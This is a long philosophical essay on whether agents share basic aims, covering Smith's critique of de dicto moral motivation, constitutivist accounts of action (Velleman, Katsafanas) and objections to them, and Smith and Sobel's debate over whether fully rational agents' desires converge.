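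Someone who wants to do what is right de dicto wants to do whatever turns out to be right. Someone who wants it de re wants to do some particular thing, such as keeping a promise to a friend, and that thing is right. The de dicto desire is a meta-level one, at least in practice, since it leads to a particular act only when the agent has a view about what is right. Lillehammer adds that the de dicto desire has to cover every case, so that if *any* act is right, the agent wants to do it. Someone who only wanted to do *some* right act could fulfil that desire by holding a door open once.

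Michael Smith criticised this desire in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as part of a debate about whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. Internalists, including Smith, say that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, unless they suffer from weakness of will or some other practical irrationality. Externalists say that the judgement motivates only people who also have a suitable desire.

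Smith imagined someone who has always voted for the libertarian party, until a friend convinces him that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If he is good and strong-willed, he will be motivated to vote for them. His old desire to vote libertarian can't explain this. According to Smith, an externalist has to say that the voter wanted all along to do whatever is right, and that this desire, together with his new belief, produced the new motivation.

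Smith thought this gives a false picture of good people, because they care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. He borrowed an example from Bernard Williams, about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes saving her is right, he has "one thought too many". Smith called this a moral fetish, because the man cares about rightness itself and not about what makes the act right, such as his wife's life.

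The example is persuasive, but it does not show that there is always something wrong with wanting to do what is right. Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and tempted to have an affair with a charming man she meets at a party. She believes it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but for the moment she does not care about them. She goes home because she wants to do what is right. Lillehammer also describes a father who learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if the father reports him. The father believes that he ought to go to the police, and he goes. It would be strange to think less of him for having no direct desire to send his son to his death.

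Other externalists have questioned whether their view must make the desire to be moral a good person's only basic motive. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) surveys their replies. Sigrun Svavarsdóttir points out that an externalist can treat this desire as one of several things that good people want for their own sake. A concern that begins with the desire to be moral can also become independent of it, as when a child who learned to be polite because it was right grows up to care about politeness directly. Jonas Olson suggests that the desire could act as a backup when a person's more direct concerns are too weak to move her.

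James Dreier proposed that good people have a second-order desire, a desire *to desire* to do what is right. When the voter changes his mind, this desire causes him to acquire a new desire to vote for the social democrats. He wants this for its own sake, not as a means to doing what is right. Similarly, someone who arranges to acquire a taste for avocados ends up really liking avocados.

Bosco adds that we don't usually see anything wrong with similar desires outside morality. Someone who wants to eat whatever is healthy, and changes her breakfast when the medical evidence changes, does not seem to have a health fetish. Smith could answer that food is usually a means to health, whereas a wife should not be a means to doing right. That seems correct, but it doesn't address the cases of the affair and the murderer. Smith's criticism applies to someone who has *only* the general desire, and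 most people who want to do what is right also care about other people directly.

If these replies are correct, the desire to do what is right can change what someone does, whereas a general desire to have one's present desires satisfied favours the same choices those desires already favoured. The woman at the party acts against the strongest of her other desires. But her desire to do what is right leads her to go home only because she believes an affair would be wrong. If she had believed she had a duty to leave her husband, the same desire might have led her to do so.

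A libertarian and a social democrat who each want the right party to win, whichever that is, share a goal if there is a single correct answer. They want the same outcome but disagree about which one it is, as Ann and Ben do about the operation. At least one of them is mistaken, and would want to change sides on discovering it. By contrast, when Ann and Ben each want their own wants satisfied, neither has to be mistaken about anything.

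This holds only if "right" means the same thing for both of them and gives them the same aims. If "right" means "right by my own standards", two people with different standards want different outcomes. And on Parfit's agent-relative theories, people can share a moral view and still have different aims. For example, if every parent ought to put their own children first, two parents with one place left in a lifeboat may both want to do what is right and know what that is, yet each try to save their own child.

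### Would full information end the disagreement?

One test of whether two people share a goal is whether they would still be opposed if both knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Ann and Ben would stop arguing about the operation, because they would know whether it would cure their daughter. Learning about the right mattress might also end their quarrel over the thermostat, if sleep was all Ann wanted. But if she wants a cool room for its own sake, they could know everything about the room and each other and still want different temperatures.

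The libertarian and the social democrat are a harder case. Some of their disagreement is probably about facts, such as how a tax will affect wages, and better information would reduce it. They might also disagree about how much liberty matters compared with equality. More information could settle that only if the question has a correct answer.

Aquinas and Locke would expect different results from the test in a world without an afterlife. Locke's patient could know exactly what the wine would do to him and keep drinking. Aquinas would say that a man who still preferred riches had overlooked something. But Aquinas tied the right choice to well-ordered affections as well as to true beliefs, so information alone might not change the man's mind.

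The test is less clear if learning more can change what people want for its own sake. If Ann could feel what the cold does to Ben's joints, she might stop caring so much about having the room at 18 °C. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people would come to want the same things. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks the earlier book was wrong about what makes such basic desires open to rational criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

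Even if full information did make people's basic desires more alike, it might not give them a common aim. Francis and Charles were already very much alike. Each could have known everything about Milan, including how badly the other wanted it, and still wanted it for himself.

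## Aims said to be present in every action

Kant wanted principles that bind every rational being, and he thought that no desire people merely happen to have could supply them. Constitutivists argue that there is an aim every agent must have, because it is part of what makes behaviour an action, and anyone who lacked it would not be acting at all. If they are right, all agents share at least one drive, and nobody can disown it by saying that they want other things.

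### What a chess player has to want

Constitutivists usually explain the idea with chess. Suppose Leo moves his pieces according to the rules but makes no effort to checkmate his opponent, or even to draw. Katsafanas holds that Leo is not playing chess. A player can have other aims too, such as enjoying herself or teaching her opponent a new move, and she may pass up a checkmate to make the game last. But if she gives up trying to win or draw altogether, she is no longer playing.

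A mother who plays chess to lose, so that her son will enjoy his birthday, looks like a counterexample to the claim that every chess player aims to win. Katsafanas would say that she is doing something more complicated, in which a further aim overrules the usual one. Saying that she is playing chess is true but leaves out something important, like saying that a candidate at a job interview is talking. This reply is reasonable for chess, which people invented and can define as they like. It is riskier for action, because a philosopher who reclassifies every action without the aim as some other kind of behaviour makes the claim true by definition, without discovering a motive that agents share.

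The aim of checkmate gives chess players a standard of success. If taking a bishop brings checkmate closer, a player has a reason to take it. Katsafanas calls the general principle Success. On this principle, if someone aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for them and gives them reasons for action. A player can fail to achieve checkmate and still be playing, because playing only requires trying to achieve it. Similarly, an action could have its constitutive aim and still be a bad action.

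Now suppose that action itself has a constitutive aim, G. The argument runs:

1. Everyone who acts aims at G.
2. Whoever aims at something has a reason to do what would achieve it.
3. So everyone who acts has a reason to do what would achieve G.

It is hard to find G because walking to a shop, robbing it and taking a nap have no obvious aim in common, and a constitutivist can't simply write one into the definition of action. Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while trying to obey the traffic laws, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But that conclusion depends entirely on the definition, which is false, since someone in a getaway car is still driving even if they aren't trying to obey the traffic laws.

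David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas each argue that a particular motive is present in every action. Christine Korsgaard starts instead from principles of choice, Michael Smith from ideal rationality, and Sharon Street from valuing.

### Understanding what one is doing

Velleman starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that people who do something intentionally know what they are doing without having to gather evidence. A woman walking to her office knows where she is going without watching her own movements, while a detective following her might have to watch them to find out.

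Velleman argues that people want to know what they are doing, and usually satisfy this desire in advance. They form an expectation about what they will do, and then do it partly because that makes the expectation true. Katsafanas illustrates this with a pot of coffee. He knows that he would like a cup. If he goes to the kitchen and pours one, he will understand what he is doing, but if he empties the pot into the sink, he won't. His desire to know what he is doing therefore inclines him towards pouring a cup.

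As Katsafanas reconstructs it, the argument has five steps:

1. Someone who acts intentionally knows immediately what she is doing.
2. The best explanation is that she wants to know this, and fulfils the desire by forming expectations that make themselves true.
3. So this desire is among the causes of every intentional action, and is part of what makes it an action.
4. So action has a constitutive aim, which is to understand what one is doing.
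5. By Success, everyone who acts has a reason to do what she can understand herself as doing.

The desire to make sense of oneself explains some behavior that other motives leave puzzling. People who walk into a room and forget why they came tend to stop until they remember, even if nothing depends on it. Someone who has long thought of herself as punctual may leave early for a party where nobody will notice when she arrives. This desire can therefore change what a person does, unlike a general desire to have one's present desires satisfied.

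It can also change things for the worse. Imagine that a debtor begs for another month from a loan shark who has always seen himself as a hard man. If the loan shark breaks the debtor's windows, he will know what he is doing and why, because this is how he collects debts. If he gives him the month, he will be unable to explain why. By Velleman's standard, he has a stronger reason to break the windows.

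Velleman thinks that the aim of self-understanding supports norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". It might favour morality because immoral conduct can be hard to reconcile with the rest of a person's life. For example, a loan shark who adores his own children and terrorises other people's may have trouble making sense of himself, and if he lies about his work, he has to keep his stories consistent. But he could solve the problem either by being kinder to debtors or by deciding that only family matters. Both would help him understand himself better, so a person can satisfy the aim equally well by being consistently immoral.

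Whether every action has this aim depends partly on what we count as an action. A man who locks his front door out of habit can usually say what he is doing if someone asks at the time, which is all the first step requires. A woman drumming her fingers in a meeting may not know she is doing it. Velleman can reasonably say that she isn't acting intentionally, but then the aim is not present in everything agents do. If she is doodling instead, she knows that she is doodling, but she may not know why she is drawing a boat or want to find out.

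Self-defeating acts fit the theory well. Locke's drunkard breaks his resolution when he goes to the tavern, but he has gone there so often that staying home would puzzle him more. A man who rolls a die to choose between Norway and Portugal for his holiday can understand this as the sort of thing he does to keep life interesting. Almost any act makes sense under some description, so an agent who wants to do a particular thing can often satisfy the aim by changing how she thinks of it.

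Katsafanas raises a more serious problem. Velleman's theory works only if people have more reason to do what gives them more self-understanding, but the argument from immediate knowledge shows at most that everyone who acts wants *some*. A person can want to know about quantum physics and be content with a popular book. A man can want to know that he is phoning his sister and prefer not to know why he phones her only when he has been drinking. Katsafanas concludes that Velleman starts with a modest account of action and then relies on a much stronger one. This seems right, and it weakens even the loan shark's reason to be consistent, since he knows that he is letting the debtor off and may be content with that knowledge.

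Even the stronger aim would leave most object-level goals open. Ann thinks of herself as someone who likes a cool room, so turning the heating down makes sense to her, while turning it up makes sense to Ben, who thinks of himself as liking a warm one. Both want to understand their own behaviour, and they can do that without wanting the same temperature.

### Meeting and overcoming resistance

Katsafanas thinks that action has two constitutive aims. The first is to be fully active in what one does. On his account, a person is fully active if she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew everything about her motives. This condition is meant to distinguish deliberately snubbing someone from avoiding him because of an unnoticed anxiety. Katsafanas argues that everyone who acts reflectively has this aim. But it gives little guidance, because it leaves open what the person's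 approval should be based on.

The second aim, which Katsafanas takes from Friedrich Nietzsche's account of drives, has more content. A Nietzschean drive, unlike Hull's, is a tendency towards a kind of activity, such as aggression or sex, and its object is only an occasion for that activity. An aggressive man might direct his aggression at a business rival, a tennis opponent or a slow waiter. Beating the rival does not end his drive, and he finds someone else to fight.

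Katsafanas argues from this structure as follows:

1. Drives motivate our actions.
2. A drive inclines us to engage in an activity, and attaining an object does not bring the drive to an end.
3. So someone acting on a drive keeps seeking new objects for the activity.
4. In seeking new objects, we seek new resistances.
5. So every action that comes from a drive aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, as well as at its particular end.

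Nietzsche used the term "will to power" for the aim of seeking out difficulties and overcoming them. This aim can be present in ordinary work, such as Katsafanas's own example of writing a chapter. He says he aims to write it in a way that creates difficulties for him to overcome. The theory also fits the behavior of Harlow's monkeys, whose work on puzzles was hard to explain as relief from a need.

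The fourth step is the weakest. A man eating peanuts reaches for one after another, and no single peanut completes the activity. But if the shells were much harder to open, he might well switch to crisps. He seeks new objects without seeking the resistance that comes with them. He makes an effort to open the shells as William James's liner burns coal to make its voyage, but the effort is not his purpose.

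The first step is doubtful too, at least as a claim about every action. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, says that both drives and desires for particular objects move us. If a woman turns off a lamp simply because she wants it off, the argument does not show that she is looking for a challenge.

Habits and idle acts make the difficulty worse. People take lifts, pay their bills automatically and keep their favourite mug at the front of the shelf, all to meet *less* resistance. A defender could say they are saving their energy for something harder. That may be true of a surgeon who takes the lift to the operating theatre, but not of someone who takes it so that she can lie down. A self-defeating act may satisfy half the aim. A student who goes drinking the night before an exam makes sure he will meet resistance, but he is less likely to overcome it.

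The argument also rests on facts about how human beings are motivated. It would not apply to an agent that acted on beliefs and desires but had no drives. So even if every step were sound, it would establish a common drive for humans, and perhaps other animals, rather than for every rational agent.

If the pursuit of resistance were a motive in all our actions, someone who approved of her action in full knowledge of her motives would have to approve of that pursuit. She would therefore have to reject any value that condemned it. A man whose ideal is a life of ease in which nothing opposes him would have to revise that ideal. Someone who hopes to extinguish all striving might have to revise his too, although the training would itself involve overcoming resistance.

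But the aim does not determine which resistance to seek. The chemist looking for a cure for her brother, a mountaineer, and a burglar who enjoys the challenge of the newest locks can all satisfy it. It may even encourage conflict, because opposing other people is a very good way to meet resistance. Francis I and Charles V could each have satisfied it by fighting the other for Milan.

Katsafanas thinks these aims yield a number of interesting conclusions, but he does not try to derive all of modern morality from them. He thinks the reasons they provide have to compete with reasons from people's other aims. For example, a chess player aims at checkmate, but her wish to enjoy the game may give her a good reason to delay it. Katsafanas acknowledges that an aim's inescapability does not settle how much weight it has, so other reasons could in principle always outweigh the ones it gives.

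### From having an aim to having a reason

Even if one of these aims is present in every action, the constitutivist still has to show that it gives people reasons, and this depends on the Success principle.

Silverstein (2016) argues in *Teleology and Normativity* that it is easy to mistake a description for a reason. A good knife cuts well, so a knife made of cotton is a bad knife. But this alone gives nobody, not even a knife-maker, a reason to make knives out of steel. A knife-maker has such a reason if she or her customers need something that cuts. Similarly, arsenic is a very good poison, but that alone gives nobody a reason to use it. If all actions aim at self-understanding, those that achieve it succeed by that standard, but this does not settle whether anyone has a reason to meet the standard.

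Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, makes a related criticism of Velleman and Katsafanas, who both treat constitutive aims as goals that agents pursue. Singh argues that a goal shared by everyone explains why a standard applies to everyone but not why it has authority over anyone. Katsafanas derives reasons from goals by assuming that people should pursue their ends, and Singh objects that this assumes a norm when constitutivism was supposed to explain where norms come from.

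The assumption is also controversial, since Jo's plan to murder Jay did not seem to give Jo a reason to pick up a cleaver. Katsafanas answers such cases by suggesting that rationality may require only that people either take the means to an end or give up the end. Nobody can give up a constitutive aim and go on acting, so agents would have to take the means to it. This answer does not depend on the stronger claim that every aim gives a reason, but it still assumes a requirement of rationality, which is what Singh wants explained.

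Singh's next criticism begins with belief, which philosophers often describe as aiming at truth. Someone considering whether to believe that it is raining thinks about whether it *is* raining, not about whether the belief would cheer her up. Suppose a disposition to seek the truth governs her beliefs. If it is strong enough to explain why only evidence matters when she deliberates, it should also prevent wishful thinking, which obviously happens. If it is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, it can't explain why only evidence matters. Singh takes this dilemma from Nishi Shah, whose arguments led Velleman to stop treating the aim of belief as a goal, and extends it to fear, which is appropriate only if its object is dangerous. The dilemma counts against using goals to explain the standards for beliefs, emotions and actions all at once, though it does not refute a theory about action alone.

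Singh also points out that goals belong to agents, not to actions or beliefs. When Velleman says that action aims at self-understanding, he means that people who act are motivated to understand themselves. Singh complains that this turns constitutivism into the familiar view that reasons depend on what people want, plus the claim that everyone shares one desire. The complaint makes clear that these theories depend on a claim about psychology, and that the examples of peanuts and lifts are relevant evidence. This may disappoint someone who hoped to find norms in the nature of action itself.

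Singh's alternative replaces goals with commitments. Someone who believes it is raining represents this as true and commits herself to its truth, and that act of will makes the belief correct only if it is raining. Singh thinks an intentional action similarly involves representing what one is doing as something that makes sense. This gives a rival explanation of the fact Velleman began with. A woman may know she is walking to her office because her conception of what she is doing is part of the action, rather than because she desires self-knowledge. If so, every action could have a standard even if agents shared no common drive.

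Singh does not say which actions this standard would favour. He also openly compares creating norms by acts of will to conjuring. Readers who doubt that a goal can produce a reason may find it just as hard to believe that a commitment can.

### When values differ or change

People disagree about what is valuable, and their values change over time. A theory that bases values on something fixed should be able to explain both. In *Not a Good Fix*, Klenk and van de Poel (2023) argue that Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of constitutivism cannot. On her view, what some kinds of thing are determines what makes them good, so anyone who knows what an umbrella is also knows, roughly, what a good umbrella is.

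Their main example is the Junkers G.38, an aircraft that carried up to 34 passengers in great comfort in the 1930s. It was an excellent airliner then, but it would be a poor one now, because it was deafeningly loud and had few seats. Suppose two well-informed people disagree about whether it is a good airliner. Both know what an airliner is, so on Thomson's theory both know the standard for a good one. The most likely explanation is that one is comparing it with aircraft of the 1930s and the other with modern ones, in which case they don't really disagree.

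Changes in standards are also hard for the theory to explain. Many people now expect a good airliner to have low emissions, which nobody expected in the 1930s. This looks like a new standard for the same kind of thing. But if the kind itself fixes the standard, it is unclear how the standard could change while the kind stayed the same.

These objections don't apply directly to Velleman or Katsafanas, because a constant aim can support different values in different circumstances. Klenk and van de Poel mention duelling among aristocrats, which died out partly because weapons changed. A nobleman in 1650 might have understood why he was fighting a duel over an insult, while a descendant who did the same today would be baffled by his own behaviour. Velleman can say that both wanted to make sense of what they did. But then changes in weapons and customs, rather than the shared aim, explain why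 their values differ.

Velleman has more trouble with disagreement. If the nobleman says he has a reason to fight and his descendant denies having one, each may be right about himself. To show that they disagree about whether anyone should fight duels, a constitutivist needs an aim that favours the same answer for both, and self-understanding does not seem to be one.

### Why be an agent?

In 2006 David Enoch published an objection to the whole strategy. Katsafanas introduces it with two people who seem to be playing chess but move their rooks diagonally. When he complains that they are breaking the rules, they say they prefer their own version, which he calls "shmess". The rules of chess give shmess players no reason to move their rooks differently.

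Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. If we tell a shmagent that all agents aim at self-understanding, it can reply that it is happy not to be an agent and ask why it should become one. If we can answer only by giving it an independent reason to be an agent, then constitutivism does not explain the source of all reasons.

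Katsafanas answers that whether shmactions are possible depends on what "action" means. If the word covers everything done intentionally, there can be no shmactions, because a shmaction would be something done intentionally that was not an action. But the constitutivist then has to show that the aim is present in everything done intentionally. If it is present only in some richer kind of action, people can act intentionally without it. For example, if a woman takes the lift so that she can lie down, and seeks no resistance in doing so, she acts intentionally without Katsafanas's second aim.

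Luca Ferrero defended constitutivism in 2009 by arguing that agency is inescapable. We can stop playing chess and ask whether the game is worth playing, but we are still agents when we ask whether agency is worth it, because only agents ask for reasons and weigh them. If Ferrero is right, a shmagent cannot raise the question that was meant to undermine constitutivism.

An agent can still ask why he should pursue an aim he cannot escape. Katsafanas mentions religious ascetics, who may believe they can never get rid of their desires for sex and comfort but fight them anyway. Someone could take the same attitude to a constitutive aim. Velleman replies that a person who asks why he should aim at self-understanding is asking to understand himself, so he already relies on the aim he is questioning. This ingenious reply shows only that he wants to understand himself on this one point. It also would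 not work for the aim of seeking resistance, since someone can ask why he should seek out difficulties while hoping for an easy answer.

Katsafanas relies instead on the other aim he attributes to every action, which is to approve of what one does in full knowledge of one's motives. If the pursuit of resistance is behind everything we do, we can achieve this aim only by accepting that pursuit. An ascetic might agree but reject the pursuit, and so conclude that he can never fully approve of anything he does. His view would be bleak, and he would fail to achieve one of his aims, but it is hard to see what fact he would have overlooked.

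In 2011 Enoch also objected that being unable to avoid something does not mean that one should do it. An alcoholic may have an inescapable craving, but that doesn't mean he should have another drink. Katsafanas replies that constitutivists argue from what people inescapably *aim* at, not from what they inescapably do. Tripping on a pavement has a standard of success only when it is done on purpose, as by an actor. Katsafanas accepts that an alcoholic who aims to have another drink has a reason to have it, though his other aims may outweigh that reason. On this view, any aim gives a reason, and an inescapable aim gives one to everybody. This answers Enoch if we accept Success, but it means that a constitutive aim gets its authority in the same way as the aim of having another drink.

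Silverstein has also defended the view that we cannot question agency from outside it. But in *Teleology and Normativity* he argues that constitutivists also need an account of what reasons are that does not already mention reasons or other norms. Suppose, for example, that a reason for an action is simply something that helps make the action intelligible to the person who does it. Then someone who granted that an act served the aim of intelligibility could not sensibly ask whether that counted in its favour. But many people would say that the loan shark has an excellent reason to spare the debtor, whether or not doing so makes sense to the loan shark, and they would take this as evidence against such an account.

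Another reply is that constitutivists don't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. What explains a fact need not be a fact of the same kind. A football is round because of how its panels fit together, but the panels don't have to be round. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why people have reasons even if there is no prior reason to be an agent. Such a reason also wouldn't help constitutivists. If it came from agency, they would still have to explain how agency produces reasons, and if it came from elsewhere, agency would not be the ultimate source of reasons.

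This reply seems to defeat the demand for a reason to be an agent, but constitutivists still have to explain *how* an aim produces a reason, as Singh and Silverstein ask them to. Some sympathisers, including Hanson, also deny that the norms have to be completely inescapable.

Even if Ferrero is right, the conditions no agent can escape are fairly minimal. Anyone who asks for reasons must be able to weigh one consideration against another, and probably has some idea of what she is doing. Ann and Ben both meet these conditions while they argue about the thermostat. A constitutivist would need a richer aim to tell either of them how to set it, such as understanding oneself as fully as possible or seeking out resistance. The evidence that every action has an aim like that is much weaker. Even a richer aim might not bring them to agree, because if Ann sought resistance in everything she did, her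 dispute with Ben would serve that aim.

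## Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Even if no rich aim is present in every action, agents might come to want the same things by correcting their mistakes. Better information would end Ann and Ben's argument about the operation. Some philosophers think desires in general work like this, so that any two agents who reasoned perfectly would end up wanting the same things, whatever they wanted at the start.

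### Reasoning without error

Philosophers call this kind of thought experiment idealisation. They imagine an agent without its errors and ask what it would then want. Michael Smith's version in *The Moral Problem* builds on one by Bernard Williams. According to *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999), a fully rational agent in Smith's version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes choosing effective means, imagining the options adequately, and working out what would count as something one wants, such as an entertaining evening. Smith added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care whether her desires are coherent and justified.

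By this standard, even a woman who sensibly leaves a building because of a false fire alarm is not fully rational. The coherence requirement is also demanding. A man who wants to relieve pain in every animal except otters, and can't say how otters differ, could make his desires more general and unified by including them.

Smith treats the ideal version of a person as an adviser, not as a model to copy. Suppose a man wants as much pleasure as possible in the long run, and an apple would serve this better than a chocolate. The ideal version of him would eat the apple. But if resisting the chocolate would take self-control so painful that the pain outweighed the benefit, his ideal version would want him to eat the chocolate.

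None of these conditions specifies what the agent must end up wanting. If we counted people as fully rational only when they wanted others to flourish, all fully rational people would want this by definition. Smith's claim is interesting because he tried to derive agreement from the procedure alone.

Sobel and several others doubt that the procedure even makes sense. For instance, one mind may not be able to fully appreciate both a hermit's contentment and a politician's love of crowds, since appreciating one might interfere with appreciating the other. Sobel sets this problem aside, and his other objections apply even if someone solves it.

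### What would count as agreement

Ann and Ben might agree about every reason each of them has. They could both say that she has a reason to turn the dial down and that he has a reason to turn it up. Sobel notes that fully rational people could agree in this way however much their desires differed.

On Sobel's reading, Smith made the stronger claim that fully rational agents would have desires with the same *de se* content, meaning that their desires would match when each agent stated them in the first person. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same state of affairs, but our desires don't match *de se*, because you want the slice for yourself and I want it for someone else. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, our desires do match *de se*, as Francis's and Charles's did over Milan. So agents could agree in Smith's sense without sharing a goal.

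Whether two people want the same thing also depends on how we describe what they want. They may both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may share only a desire to hear music. If the description is general enough, we can probably always find something that all rational agents want, such as to avoid mistakes. But if a defender of convergence moved to a more general description whenever two people wanted different things, the claim that rational agents want the same things would be safe from counterexamples only because it had so little content.

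Tastes seem to be a counterexample, since perfect reasoning is unlikely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, the good wine at a local bar would be a reason for him to go there. Ann and Ben could agree in the same way. Each might want the room cool if they like cool rooms and warm if they like warm ones. They would share this conditional desire and still turn the dial in opposite directions.

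The reply doesn't work for every preference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants to avoid being cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an ideal. Sobel argues that rational agents would fully converge only if they agreed about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also shared the same ideals.

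Fully rational agents would want the same things only if they agreed about more than morality. Someone might want to dress fashionably even when she doesn't care how she looks, without thinking that other people are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. If fully rational agents agreed about everything, she would either lose this ideal on becoming fully rational or learn that everyone ought to have it, and neither seems likely.

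### Whether reasons depend on agreement

Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* that the concept of a reason requires that fully rational agents would end up with the same desires. On his view, if they would not, nobody has a normative reason to do anything.

One of his arguments was that people who disagree about reasons are talking about the same thing. If reasons depended on each person's desires, "a reason" would mean a reason for Ann when Ann said it and a reason for Ben when Ben said it, so they could not contradict each other. Sobel replies that they can both talk about *Ann's* reasons. Whether she has a reason to turn the dial down depends on what she would want if she deliberated properly, and Ben can be right or wrong about this, just as he can about how red wine affects the body. Sobel accepts that a Humean probably can't defend reasons that apply to all rational agents as such,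 but it does not follow that there are no reasons.

Smith also argued that without convergence, what people would want after perfect reasoning would depend on what they happened to want beforehand. He thought something so arbitrary could not have any authority. But a liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this way, and it still seems to give a person a reason to choose chocolate. Humeans think all reasons depend on desires like this one, so Smith could not refute them by assuming that arbitrary desires don't give reasons.

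Smith's claim also has the strange consequence that if you reasoned perfectly, and then learned that someone else who reasoned perfectly had ended up with different desires, you would have no reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and he seems right. He suggests that Smith could instead have said that you have a reason to do something only if all rational agents would want it in the relevant circumstances, so that disagreement about one thing would not remove reasons for everything else. Sobel rejects even this weaker claim, because he thinks that liking chocolate is enough to give him a reason to choose it, whether or not other agents would want it.

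Smith has since conceded much of this. He now says he was wrong to worry about arbitrariness in non-moral reasons, because that arbitrariness reflects the fact that people can decide for themselves how to live. He still thinks moral reasons have to be the same for everyone.

### Whether to expect agreement

Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious but reasoning alone can establish. He added that argument had helped end some disagreements that once looked as hopeless as today's.

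Sobel gives other explanations for this agreement. Many of the arguments that persuaded people contained errors of fact or logic. The listeners were often in no position to object, or shared the speaker's upbringing and culture. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. People who share words such as "cruel" and "brave" also agree about a lot before they start arguing, so an argument between them may reveal that agreement rather than create it.

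For history to support Smith's claim, people from radically different cultures must have repeatedly come to agree because of facts and logic. Smith shared Parfit's hope that ethics might make progress now that fewer people base it on religion. But Sobel points out that this hope weakens the historical evidence, because much past agreement depended on religious authority.

The short blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends convergence by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone. It suggests that we have just as much reason to expect agreement between maximally coherent sets of desires as between maximally coherent sets of a priori beliefs. The comparison gives anyone who expects agreement in logic but not in ethics some reason to reconsider. But logicians may agree because there is a fact they are all trying to get right, and not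 only because each is coherent. It is not clear that Ann is trying to get anything right when she wants a temperature of 18 °C.

In 2024 Smith said he had failed to show that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. Part of the difficulty is that the agreement would have to include every *possible* fully rational being. If everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would all agree, but their agreement would not make morality objective, because there could have been people who agreed on something else.

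Smith illustrates another difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at reasoning, and each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and wants the greatest total welfare, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist and wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether either has made a mistake, we need to know which premises deserve to be believed. We can't define these as the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want.

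### What an ideal agent must want

Smith's newer argument, which he has developed since 2011, starts from what an agent is. According to Smith, an agent is something with the capacities to know the world and to realise its desires in it. He thinks agents, like knives, have a built-in standard. An ideal agent fully has both capacities and exercises them *robustly*, meaning it would still do so in different circumstances.

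Davis (2016) explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* that the capacity to know the world and the capacity to realise one's desires can conflict. Suppose a singer wants, for its own sake, to believe that she has perfect pitch. To realise this desire robustly, she would have to keep believing it even against the evidence, which would make her worse at knowing the world. The conflict would disappear if she had a stronger desire not to interfere with her own ability to form beliefs, and Smith concludes that an ideal agent would have such a desire. The same problem arises if she wants to believe next year that she has perfect pitch, so an ideal agent would also want to protect her future capacities and make sure that she will have them.

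Smith then extends this to other people, concluding that an ideal agent wants everyone to have these capacities and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He calls these the desires to help and not to interfere. On his theory, a person's reasons depend on what her ideal counterpart would want for her. If every ideal counterpart has these two desires, everyone has a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever they actually want.

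In his 2024 paper, Smith supports this by comparing two conceptions of an ideal agent. A Humean's ideal agent has self-control and a coherent version of the desires she started with. But she may fail to do what she has most reason to do, because her future desires may conflict with her present ones or other people may get in her way. To avoid interference, she needs other people to have desires that fit with hers, or she needs enough power to dominate them or enough distance from them. On Smith's conception, ideal agents all want to help and not to interfere. They will succeed more reliably than Humean ideal agents if they live among other ideal agents like themselves, and Smith thinks this is a reason to prefer his conception.

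The comparison shows that a community of helpful agents would do well, but this does not make an unhelpful agent defective *as an agent*. Similarly, burglars would succeed more reliably in a town where nobody locked their doors, but a burglar is no worse at burglary because his neighbours have good locks or because he locks his own door.

Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, objects to an earlier step. An ideal agent might stay coherent because she follows a principle of rationality, or because she is psychologically unable to become incoherent. If the singer cannot believe something against the evidence, she doesn't need an extra desire to prevent it. Smith answers that an agent also has to act to keep her capacities, and only a desire would move her to do so. This is a fair point about getting enough sleep, for example, but the singer might get enough sleep simply because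 she wants to sing well.

Michael Bukoski questioned why an ideal agent should preserve itself, since a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that even a missile has to keep working until its job is done, and that an agent's job is never done. Lindeman compares realising one's basic desires, such as caring for one's family or staying healthy, to spending time with friends, which is never completed in the way that telling a joke is completed by the punch line. That is plausible for those desires, but a mother whose only basic desire is to save her child's life, at the cost of her own, seems more like the missile, because her job can be finished.

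### From one's future self to other people

The most important step in Smith's argument goes from the agent's own future to everybody else. In 2011 he argued that agents have to rely on other people as well as themselves. Other people can deceive them, for example, or leave them free to think. An agent who wanted to protect only her own capacities would be making "an arbitrary distinction" between herself and the others she relies on.

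Bukoski objected that this assumes a person's relation to others is relevantly similar to her relation to her future self. An obvious difference is that her future self will be *her*. Smith has also argued that this difference doesn't matter. He thinks that if someone changed so much in the middle of a long calculation that a different person finished it, the reasons for keeping the calculation free from interference would be the same. But they may be the same only if what matters is that the calculation gets finished, and an agent could care instead about finishing it herself.

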